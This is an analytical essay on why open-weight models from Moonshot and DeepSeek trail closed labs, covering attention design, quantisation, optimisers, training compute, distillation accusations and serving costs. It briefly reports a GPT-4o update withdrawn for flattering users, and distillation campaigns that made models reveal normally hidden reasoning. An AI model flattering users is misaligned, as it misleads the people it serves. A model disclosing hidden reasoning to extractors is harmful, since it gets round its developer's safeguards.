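Attention is the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. For every token, an attention layer computes a key, which describes the information the token offers, and a value, which holds that information. When the model processes a later token, it computes a query, compares it with all the earlier keys, and averages the values, giving the best matches the most weight. The server caches the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. Both the memory and the work per token therefore grow with the length of the text.

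An attention layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The simplest way to save computation is to use fewer heads. Moonshot gave K2 64, half as many as DeepSeek-V3. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), doubling the number would have increased the arithmetic on a 128,000-token text by 83% and lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2%.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, or MLA, instead shrinks the cache. It stores one short list of numbers per token, from which the model rebuilds the keys and values for all the heads. With K3's dimensions, ordinary attention would need 49,152 bytes per token in each layer, while MLA needs 1,152, about 43 times less. But many models already save memory by sharing keys and values among groups of heads, and MLA's cache is only 3.6 times smaller than that of a common design with eight shared sets.

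K3 goes further by using linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. In these layers each head keeps a grid of 128 by 128 numbers, however long the text is. For every new token, the model

1. fades the old contents of the grid a little,
2. removes part of what it had stored under similar keys,
3. adds the new key and value.

A query then reads from the grid in a single step, so processing token one million takes no more compute than processing token ten. The grid can't preserve every detail, so the other 24 layers still use MLA.

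A network of K3's size would need a cache of about 4.6 terabytes for a million-token text with ordinary attention, 107 gigabytes with MLA in every layer, and 28 gigabytes with K3's mixture. Below about 2,900 tokens, the mixture uses more memory than MLA alone because the grids have a fixed size.

DeepSeek V4 stores a compressed record of the text and reads only part of it. In one kind of layer, the model merges the entries for every 4 tokens into one. A small scoring network then picks the most relevant merged entries (1,024 in V4-Pro), and the model attends to those. Another kind of layer merges the entries for every 128 tokens and reads all the results. For a million-token text, the first kind reads 1,024 of 250,000 merged entries and the second reads about 7,800. Both kinds also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

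*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% as much arithmetic and 7% as much cache as V3.2. On a short prompt, nearly all the arithmetic comes from the active parameters, and V4-Pro has a third more of those than V3.2.

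Reducing the computing power needed for long texts helps in training as well as in serving. In reinforcement learning on agent tasks, a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before it gets a score, so a developer who halves the computing power needed for long texts can run up to twice as many attempts on the same chips.

### Fewer bits, a better optimiser and more text

Both V4 and K3 store their experts' weights at four bits each. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, compared with 5.6 at sixteen bits. Rounding a finished model this coarsely can damage it, so both developers round the weights during post-training, which lets the model adapt to the errors.

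This mostly saves memory. On current chips, multiplying a four-bit number by an eight-bit one is no faster than multiplying two eight-bit numbers, although DeepSeek says future chips could do it a third more efficiently. The more important step for pretraining was going from sixteen bits to eight, since Nvidia's H100 can do eight-bit arithmetic up to twice as fast. DeepSeek took that step with V3 in 2024.

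A better optimiser, the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, saves training compute. The usual optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each weight separately. A newer one, Muon, treats a whole matrix of weights together and evens out the change so that a few strong patterns in the errors don't dominate. Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight* reports that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW in Moonshot's experiments. The company also used Muon to train a model with 16 billion parameters.

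Muon made some attention scores grow out of control in larger models. Moonshot added a limit on these scores, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model then had no sudden jumps in loss during pretraining. DeepSeek switched to Muon for V4 and solved the same problem by rescaling the queries and keys instead.

Developers have also trained models on more text per parameter. Epoch AI found that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. V4-Flash has about 2,500 tokens per active parameter, more than 120 times the Chinchilla ratio. This makes the model cheaper to run but probably doesn't save training compute.

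### What the savings add up to

Moonshot's new design and training recipe for K3 cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given loss on unseen text by a factor of 2.5 compared with K2, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. That figure includes the effects of sparser experts, linear attention, better training settings and a change that lets each layer use the outputs of much earlier layers.

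At the field's historical rate of algorithmic progress, the year between the two models would have brought a gain of 2.8 times, slightly more than the 2.5 times Moonshot achieved. That rate comes from older models, and a comparison of pretraining loss leaves out any improvement in post-training. Still, a gain of 2.5 times would only just keep Moonshot level with closed labs whose methods improve at the normal rate. Closed labs also keep buying more compute. OpenAI's spending on it is tripling each year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Anthropic's is growing even faster.

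DeepSeek also improved its model somewhat while cutting training compute. By the standard rule, V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, 40% less than Epoch AI's estimate for V3.2. It uses 65% fewer active parameters per token than V3.2. In DeepSeek's own tests of the two models before post-training, V4-Flash scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks.

By Ho's test, neither result narrows the gap unless closed labs failed to make similar gains. Those labs could have copied most of these methods, and OpenAI's rapid improvement in pretraining this year suggests it has found good methods of its own. Published algorithms therefore leave much of the factor of four or five unexplained. Distillation could account for some of it, or the true lag may be longer than three or four months.

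### How much fits into a small model?

Efficiency can also mean getting the same ability from fewer parameters. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's density as its capability relative to its size, and finds that the density of open models had doubled about every three months since 2023. At that rate, a model could match the best current one with half as many parameters after three months, and a sixteenth as many after a year.

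DeepSeek's models either fit this trend or fall far short of it, depending on the starting date. V4-Flash beats V3.2 on most tests with 2.4 times fewer total parameters and 2.8 times fewer active ones. V3.2 came out less than five months earlier, so the reduction is close to the predicted rate. But V3.2 was an update of DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024. Over the 16 months between V3 and V4-Flash, a doubling every three months would have made models about 40 times smaller.

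Later data show that the trend doesn't hold for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open-weight models could recall, with release dates from September 2023 to June 2026, and fitted the equation

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × months

The coefficient *b* was 0.149, so a tenfold larger model answered about 15 percentage points more of the questions correctly. If density doubled every 3.5 months, the rate in a later version of the law, models of a fixed size should have gained 15 points a year. They gained about 1.6 points a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer small models reason much better than old ones of the same size, but they don't seem to remember more.

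DeepSeek's scores before post-training show the same contrast. They are in percent:

| Benchmark | V3.2 (671 billion) | V4-Flash (284 billion) | V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
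| FACTS Parametric (facts from memory) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |

V4-Pro is almost six times as large as V4-Flash. It is only slightly better at exam questions and school mathematics, but it recalls nearly twice as many facts. V4-Flash, however, recalls slightly more facts than V3.2 with less than half the parameters. It was trained on about twice as much text, which may have exposed it to rare facts more often. Models can apparently store somewhat more facts per parameter, even if the average over 100 models hardly changed.

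Small models can make up for some of their weaknesses by reasoning for longer. With a larger token budget, V4-Flash roughly matches V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, but it still trails on the hardest agent tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion parameters, only 23 billion of them active, that beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on one test of tool use. The K2-Horizon model trails the closed models on factual accuracy and very hard science questions. An agent with web search can look facts up, so poor recall may matter less in office work than in research, where a model has to find connections without being told to search for them.

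The best-known evidence for small models is a study that Epoch AI published in August 2025. It found that models of up to 40 billion parameters matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki. Models of this size fit on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The lag in factual recall is probably much longer, because a 40-billion-parameter model has little room for facts.

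The best open-weight models have meanwhile outgrown home computers. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 49 such cards.

### From 405 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion

In two years, the largest leading open-weight models grew almost sevenfold in total parameters, but their training compute followed a very different trend. The compute figures below come from applying the standard rule to each developer's published numbers. The range for K3 again assumes 15.5 to 50 trillion training tokens.

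| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1–3 × 10²⁵ |

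DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama and scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index with less than a tenth of the compute. Ordinary algorithmic progress would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5 in that time. Much of the remaining difference is probably because a dense model of Llama's size was inefficient, and Meta could have used a mixture of experts too. The comparison therefore shows how far DeepSeek was ahead of Meta, but it is little evidence of how DeepSeek compared with OpenAI or Anthropic, which may already have been using sparse models.

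Since mid-2025 the trend has been back towards larger training runs. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2 and used roughly 3 to 10 times as much compute. Given the 2.5-fold efficiency gain, more than half of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from using more compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same pretrained model as K3, with a much larger post-training run.

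Moonshot chose this deliberately. According to Neurohive, open-weight developers had been improving reinforcement learning while their pretrained models stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot argued that applying ever more elaborate training to the same foundation would reach a limit. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* contrasts Moonshot's approach with that of DeepSeek, which concentrated on processing long texts efficiently. The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because DeepSeek also used about three times as much pretraining compute for V4-Pro as for V3.

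Even after this growth, K3 probably used less pretraining compute than Llama 3.1 405B had two years earlier. For a while, sparse designs and better training let open-weight developers make far stronger models with less compute. To keep up in 2026, Moonshot and DeepSeek have had to increase their compute again.

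## How much do closed labs gain from private data, and open developers from copying?

Copying from closed models probably lets open-weight developers manage with several times less computing power. This saving could account for most of the factor of four or five that published algorithms leave unexplained. Closed labs also have private data, but the measured lag of open models behind closed ones shows little sign of this advantage so far. The advantage could grow, because some of the most useful data now comes from people who use AI agents at work, and most of them seem to be customers of closed labs.

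### Data from paying customers

A session with a coding agent leaves a detailed record of the programmer's request, the files the agent read, the commands it ran and what the programmer did with the result. Whether the programmer accepts a change, corrects it or gives up hints at how well the agent did. A lab can search these records for common failures and write practice tasks that target them. It can also use programmers' reactions directly as scores for reinforcement learning, release the new version and repeat the process, which researchers call online reinforcement learning.

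Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks closed labs could gain a lasting advantage this way. His post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it the "first clear technical area" where they can dominate open-weight models on capability. Any developer can collect web pages or write exam-style problems, but only a company with many users at work can see what those users ask for and where the model fails.

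Publishing the weights makes it harder for the developer to learn from how people use the model. When a host or a private company runs Kimi K3, it keeps the usage records, and Moonshot learns only from customers of its own service. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. Those companies can train their own copies on what their users do.

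There is little evidence that user feedback already matters. Lambert finds closed models more robust than open-weight models with similar scores. User feedback could explain this, but so could benchmark tuning. He is also surprised that closed labs haven't pulled further ahead. Business contracts often forbid training on customers' data. Users' approval is also an imperfect training target. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, partly blaming a new training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

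Lambert and Brand point out in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, that having few customers has one benefit for Chinese labs, which need less of their computing power for serving and can use more of it for training.

### Practice environments and expert work

Reinforcement learning also needs practice environments. An environment might contain a copy of a software project or an imitation web shop, along with a task and a program that checks the result. Good ones are hard to make because the checker must resist cheating and the task must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

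The level matters because many methods learn from differences between attempts. In GRPO, the method that DeepSeek introduced, the model tries the same task several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to learn. For eight attempts with a success rate of *p*,

chance of a useful group = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

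The chance is 99% if the model succeeds half the time but 8% if it succeeds 1% of the time. Labs therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks as their models improve, and they pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write some of them.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year. That month, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, according to Fortune (2026). The settlement is a poor guide to what labs pay for data, because it covered books that Anthropic had already downloaded from pirate sites.

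Open-weight developers can buy much of this material too. When Lambert and Brand visited Chinese labs in April 2026, the labs appeared to use surprisingly little outside data, though Brand wasn't sure the labs had told them everything. By July, they were hearing about new Chinese data companies and labs that wanted to buy. They suggest that followers may get the same environments later at a discount. The difficulty formula supports this, because tasks that have become too easy for the leader may be the right difficulty for a model several months behind.

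### What distillation copies

Distillation uses a stronger model, the teacher, to train another model, the student. Today the term usually means that a developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the good answers and trains the student to predict them token by token. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student also learns the steps that led to them.

A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this on a small scale in November 2024, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents. The team selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

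The teacher can also help with the student's reinforcement learning, either by judging its attempts or by writing new practice tasks.

Distillation originally had a narrower meaning, which was to match the teacher's full set of probabilities. Suppose a teacher continues "I really like" with "chocolate" at 50%, "coffee" at 30% and other words at 20%. A written answer contains just one of these words, while the full probabilities show how the teacher rates every alternative. The student's error at that position is

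from a written answer: −ln(student's probability for the chosen token)

from full probabilities: −Σ teacher's probability × ln(student's probability), summed over the vocabulary

Averaged over many answers sampled from the teacher, the error computed from those answers equals the error computed from the teacher's full probabilities. Both methods therefore train the student towards the same target, but training on full probabilities needs fewer examples.

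A closed service returns text and at most a few of the top token probabilities, so rivals have to train on its written answers. Closed labs can use the full probabilities to train smaller versions of their own models. Epoch AI notes that Meta went further with some Llama 4 models, training them alongside a much larger teacher model that was still being trained. An outsider could hardly do that through a paid service.

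### What is lost in a smaller student

The best-known experiment comes from DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek took several Qwen2.5 models and trained them on about 800,000 samples, most of them written by R1 with the reasoning included. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, that is only 4 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for pretraining R1's base model. (Epoch AI describes the students as matching R1's full probabilities, which seems to be a mistake.) These are the scores, in percent:

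| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student scores within ten points of R1 on every test. It uses almost as much computation per token as R1 but has a twentieth of R1's 671 billion total parameters.

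Smaller students lose much more on harder problems than on easier ones. From R1 to the 1.5-billion model, the score falls by 13 points on MATH and by 51 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The smallest student scores nine points above that, and R1 scores 46 points above it.

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning, without using R1's answers. That version scored 47% on AIME, while the distilled one scored 72.6%. For a model of this size, copying a strong reasoner clearly worked better than learning to reason from scratch. But R1 itself owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning, so someone had to do that training before there was a strong reasoner to copy.

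### From test scores to a compute saving

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho used models distilled from R1 to estimate how much pretraining compute distillation can replace. He estimated that it reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond, but by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. This gap suggests that an estimate from any single benchmark is unreliable, so he looked for models that performed well across many tests.

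His main example is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in training tokens.

Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do much worse on some other tests, however, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

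Ho concludes, with little confidence, that distillation reduces training compute several-fold, but less than tenfold. Distillation needed fewer tokens in one case and fewer parameters in another, and neither saving converts neatly into training compute. The student models were also all fairly small, and nobody has published a controlled test on a model the size of Kimi K3.

Distillation does better than shared algorithms on Ho's own test of whether a method helps the poorer side more, because the leader has no stronger model to copy from.

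### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

The alleged volumes differ enormously. Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens. Ho assumed about 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure he took from Lambert. A later US government advisory spoke of billions of tokens across millions of interactions, which suggests something nearer 1,000. The table uses both:

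| Company | Alleged exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion |

The R1 students needed about 4 billion tokens. Even on the low assumption, MiniMax collected three times as much, enough to make a real difference to post-training. DeepSeek, the company most often accused of copying, collected a small amount on either assumption. Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service.

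According to Anthropic, Moonshot and MiniMax wanted examples of coding and of agents using tools, while DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade responses for reinforcement learning. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details make the accusation fairly credible, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying data. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

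Other American labs made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models, Defense One (2026) reported. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

Soon after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of training it on outputs from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee joked in reply that building a frontier model within 15 days of Fable's release would be a world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). That count starts on 1 July, but Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days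 before K3's launch. That is far too short to pretrain K3, but long enough to collect Fable's answers and use them late in post-training. The timing therefore rules out Fable as the source of most of K3's ability but doesn't disprove the accusation. Researchers pointed out that Kratsios had offered no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

On 30 September OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for the core of another campaign, which had made OpenAI's models reveal reasoning that is normally hidden. OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Suspicious activity began at a low level on 1 July, reached 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July, and had involved 15,000 users when OpenAI stopped it on 28 July. Most of this came after K3's launch,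 so it can't explain that model. It could have helped with K3.1 Pro, but 16,000 prompts is far fewer than the millions of exchanges that Anthropic alleged.

### Washington and Beijing respond

Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, and American officials argue that some of it amounts to intellectual property theft. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In a memo the next day, the White House accused mostly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). It also conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington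 Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Commentators at Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese labs.

American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no firm commitment.

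In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies said six companies had been extracting data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The six are Alibaba, StepFun, Z.ai and the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported.

China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports the ministry's argument that American companies distil Chinese models too. Comparisons of models' favourite words offer a little independent evidence, and suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Ho has also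 heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models. He isn't sure how much weight such evidence deserves.

### How much of the progress is copied?

Anthropic says its Chinese rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. On this view, open-weight developers depend on the closed labs' spending and would fall behind without it. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and told Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered.

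Lambert thinks distillation matters less with each generation. Labs once got close to the frontier just by training on more good examples. Now copied examples mostly get a model started on a new kind of task, and the remaining gains come from large-scale reinforcement learning. A model trained only to imitate another model's outputs hasn't been trained to recover from its own mistakes.

According to Lambert and Brand, the technology writer Ben Thompson takes the opposite view, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable because a strong closed model can judge the student model's outputs. Lambert replies that this would be far too slow and expensive. A final training run at Thinking Machines Lab involved roughly 20 to 40 million attempts, and developers need a fast judge running close to their own chips.

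The cost may be less of an obstacle than Lambert suggests. If the judge read 20,000 tokens per attempt at $5 per million tokens, 30 million judgements would cost $3 million before counting the judge's own output, although long agent tasks could cost many times more. The number of judgements is a better argument against Thompson, because all the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would make up less than 1% of those 30 million. However, DeepSeek could have used Claude's grades to train its own judge, which would take far fewer grades.

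Copying may also be harder than it sounds. Researchers have repeatedly found that the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert says a leading public collection of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Qwen model, because answers from newer and better models haven't improved on it. Nobody knows why, but the student may have to see similar reasoning earlier in its training before it can benefit.

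Lambert and Brand add that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its outputs, since its public weights let rivals see its full reasoning and token probabilities. This suggests that Moonshot's own training accounts for a good part of K3's ability, though the argument isn't conclusive because a rival would still need a comparable base model.

Ho and Lambert disagree less than their emphasis suggests. If distillation cuts the compute needed by two-thirds, it saves about five months at the rate of progress before reasoning models and a little over two months at today's faster rate. Lambert likewise thinks copied samples can gain a developer "a few months" in a particular field, but he is more doubtful that the gain extends to everything a model does. If Ho is right that it does, developers who are four months behind would have been six to nine months behind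 without distillation. That is a substantial contribution, but much of their progress would still come from their own work. The published evidence does not establish that copying is the core of their strategy.

### Can closed labs prevent it?

The simplest defence is to hide the model's reasoning and show customers only a summary with the answer. This denies copiers the most useful part of the training data, since the R1 students learned from complete reasoning. But the two campaigns Anthropic and OpenAI described show that determined users can sometimes get a model to reconstruct or reveal its hidden reasoning. OpenAI has fixed the flaw behind the July campaign and says other companies' models have it too.

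Labs also ban suspicious accounts, but resellers replace them quickly. A single request for data analysis looks innocent, so Anthropic searches for thousands of similar requests spread across coordinated accounts. It has tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers had often abused, and it shares warning signs with other labs. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the security agencies recommend similar detection and sharing, as well as altering responses to suspected distillers. Anthropic is working on ways to make outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers, which is difficult because a clear, correct explanation is useful for training and to customers alike.

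A lab can protect itself more fully by keeping its best model private or offering it only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, because rivals without access can't sample its outputs. However, the lab loses revenue and some of the user feedback that Lambert considers its most promising advantage. It can still use the private model to train a smaller public one, but distillers can then copy some of the same skills from the smaller model.

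Stronger defences would also come late, because open-weight developers already have capable models to distil from in Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, and nobody can withdraw those weights. Interconnects expects that new restrictions on distillation won't determine how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The restrictions would probably hurt open-weight developers most when a closed lab develops a new kind of skill, because no open-weight model could yet provide the first examples of it.

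## Why is it cheaper to serve a model to many users at once?

Serving many users at once is cheaper because the chips can read each weight from memory once and use it for every user's tokens. Large services gain most from this, and the closed labs run some of the largest. But the saving levels off. By a rough calculation, a host gets most of it once it serves between 50 billion and a few hundred billion tokens a day on one large model. Fireworks, one such host, handles more than 40 trillion a day across all its models.

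### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A request goes through two phases. In prefill, the model reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chips process them in parallel and store the keys, values and other results used to compute later tokens. In decode, the model writes its answer. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chips have to run the network again for every token.

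Prefill and decode strain different parts of a chip. The weights sit in memory next to the arithmetic units, and the chip must fetch each weight before multiplying by it. During prefill, it applies each fetched weight to thousands of prompt tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. During decode for a single user, it applies each fetched weight to only one token and must fetch it again for the next, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

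If a hundred people are waiting for their next token, the server can process their requests as a batch. It fetches each weight once and applies it to all hundred tokens, so the step takes little longer than it would for one person.

### How many users does Kimi K3.1 Pro need?

Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. (K3's files total 1.56 terabytes because some parts use more bits.) Each Nvidia B200 chip can read 8 terabytes a second from memory, so an eight-chip server can read 64, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026). The cloud company Spheron points out that this server doesn't have enough memory to hold the model. The newer B300 has 50% more memory and reads it at the same speed, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model just fits on eight B300s.

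Reading all the weights once therefore takes

1.4 terabytes / 64 terabytes per second ≈ 22 milliseconds

Nvidia rates each of these chips at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so eight of them could do 7.9 × 10¹⁴ operations in those 22 milliseconds. With 104 billion active parameters, each token needs about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations, so the chips could process about 3,800 tokens in that time. With a smaller batch, the arithmetic units are idle for part of the time it takes to read the memory, so adding users makes each token cheaper. This stops once the batch exceeds about 3,800 tokens, because the arithmetic then takes longer than the reading.

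A single prompt of 8,000 tokens needs about 46 milliseconds of arithmetic and only 22 of reading the model's weights from memory, so combining it with other people's prompts saves little. In decode, each user normally contributes one token per step, so it takes about 3,800 simultaneous users to keep the arithmetic units busy. Real chips fall short of their rated speeds, so the true threshold could be much lower or higher.

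The same sum limits how fast each user gets an answer. A server that needs 22 milliseconds per step can take at most 45 steps a second, so each user gets at most 45 tokens a second unless the server can produce several tokens per user in one step.

### Why sparse models need larger batches

A dense model with 104 billion parameters would need the same arithmetic per token as K3.1 Pro, but the server would read only 52 gigabytes of weights. It would reach the arithmetic limit with about 140 users. K3.1 Pro has 27 times as many total parameters as active ones, so it needs 27 times as many users to reach that limit.

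Small batches also share less of the reading, because different tokens go to different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that the amount of DeepSeek-V3 a server must read at first grows almost in proportion to the batch size. The table estimates this effect for K3.1 Pro on eight chips, assuming that each token picks its 16 of 896 experts at random and that every weight takes four bits.

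| Users in the batch | Share of experts needed | Weights read per step | Reading time per token (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 52 GB | 813 |
| 16 | 25% | 371 GB | 363 |
| 128 | 90% | 1,263 GB | 154 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 1,400 GB | 21 |
| 3,800 | 100% | 1,400 GB | 6 |

Going from one user to 128 cuts the reading time per token by a factor of five, compared with a factor of 128 for a dense model. Most of the saving comes with still more users, when nearly every expert is already in use. Measurements support this general pattern. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that a batch of 32 used 50 to 60% of the experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1, compared with the 64% expected if experts were chosen at random.

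The top row suggests that a single user could get over 1,200 tokens a second, but vLLM measured 111 tokens a second on eight chips. SemiAnalysis found a similar shortfall with GLM-5. It explains that the chips run each step as many small separate programs, and that starting and synchronising them takes far longer than reading the weights for one user.

### Stored context takes up the rest of the memory

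The server also has to store each user's context, which other users can't share. For Kimi K3, each token of text takes about 27 kilobytes, and the linear-attention layers add a fixed 54 megabytes per request on each of eight chips, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), an article about the free serving program SGLang. A request with 100,000 tokens of context therefore takes up about 3.1 gigabytes.

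The chips have to read most of this for every new token. With about 450 such requests in a batch, the chips spend as much time reading contexts as reading weights. Adding more users can then cut the reading time per token by half at most. With 10,000 tokens of context each, it takes about 2,000 requests to reach the same point. A service for coding agents, whose contexts are long, therefore gets most of the benefit from a few hundred users and never reaches the arithmetic limit of 3,800. 问舟 reports that Moonshot replaced some of the full-attention layers in K3.1 Pro with sparse ones, so it should do slightly better than K3.

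Memory runs out even sooner. Eight B300 chips have roughly 2.4 terabytes, and the model's weights leave about 0.8 terabytes free, enough for about 260 requests of 100,000 tokens. The usual way of dividing a model among eight chips wastes much of that space because every chip keeps its own copy of the attention cache. With this layout, LMSYS had room for only 1.5 million tokens, or 15 such requests, and when it replayed real coding sessions, throughput collapsed at 16 sessions. When LMSYS instead stored each token's cache entry on only one chip, it had room for 12.2 million tokens, and throughput was still rising at 48 sessions.

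### How operators make large batches work

Operators have several ways to fit more users into a batch or get more out of each step. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the main ones, and that hosts such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks do too.

DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts per layer, so an eight-chip server keeps 32 of them on each chip. If an operator with 64 chips spreads the experts of one copy across all of them, instead of running eight separate copies, each chip holds only four experts per layer and applies them to the tokens of all users. Each time a chip reads an expert's weights, it uses them for eight times as many tokens, and the memory this frees can hold more contexts.

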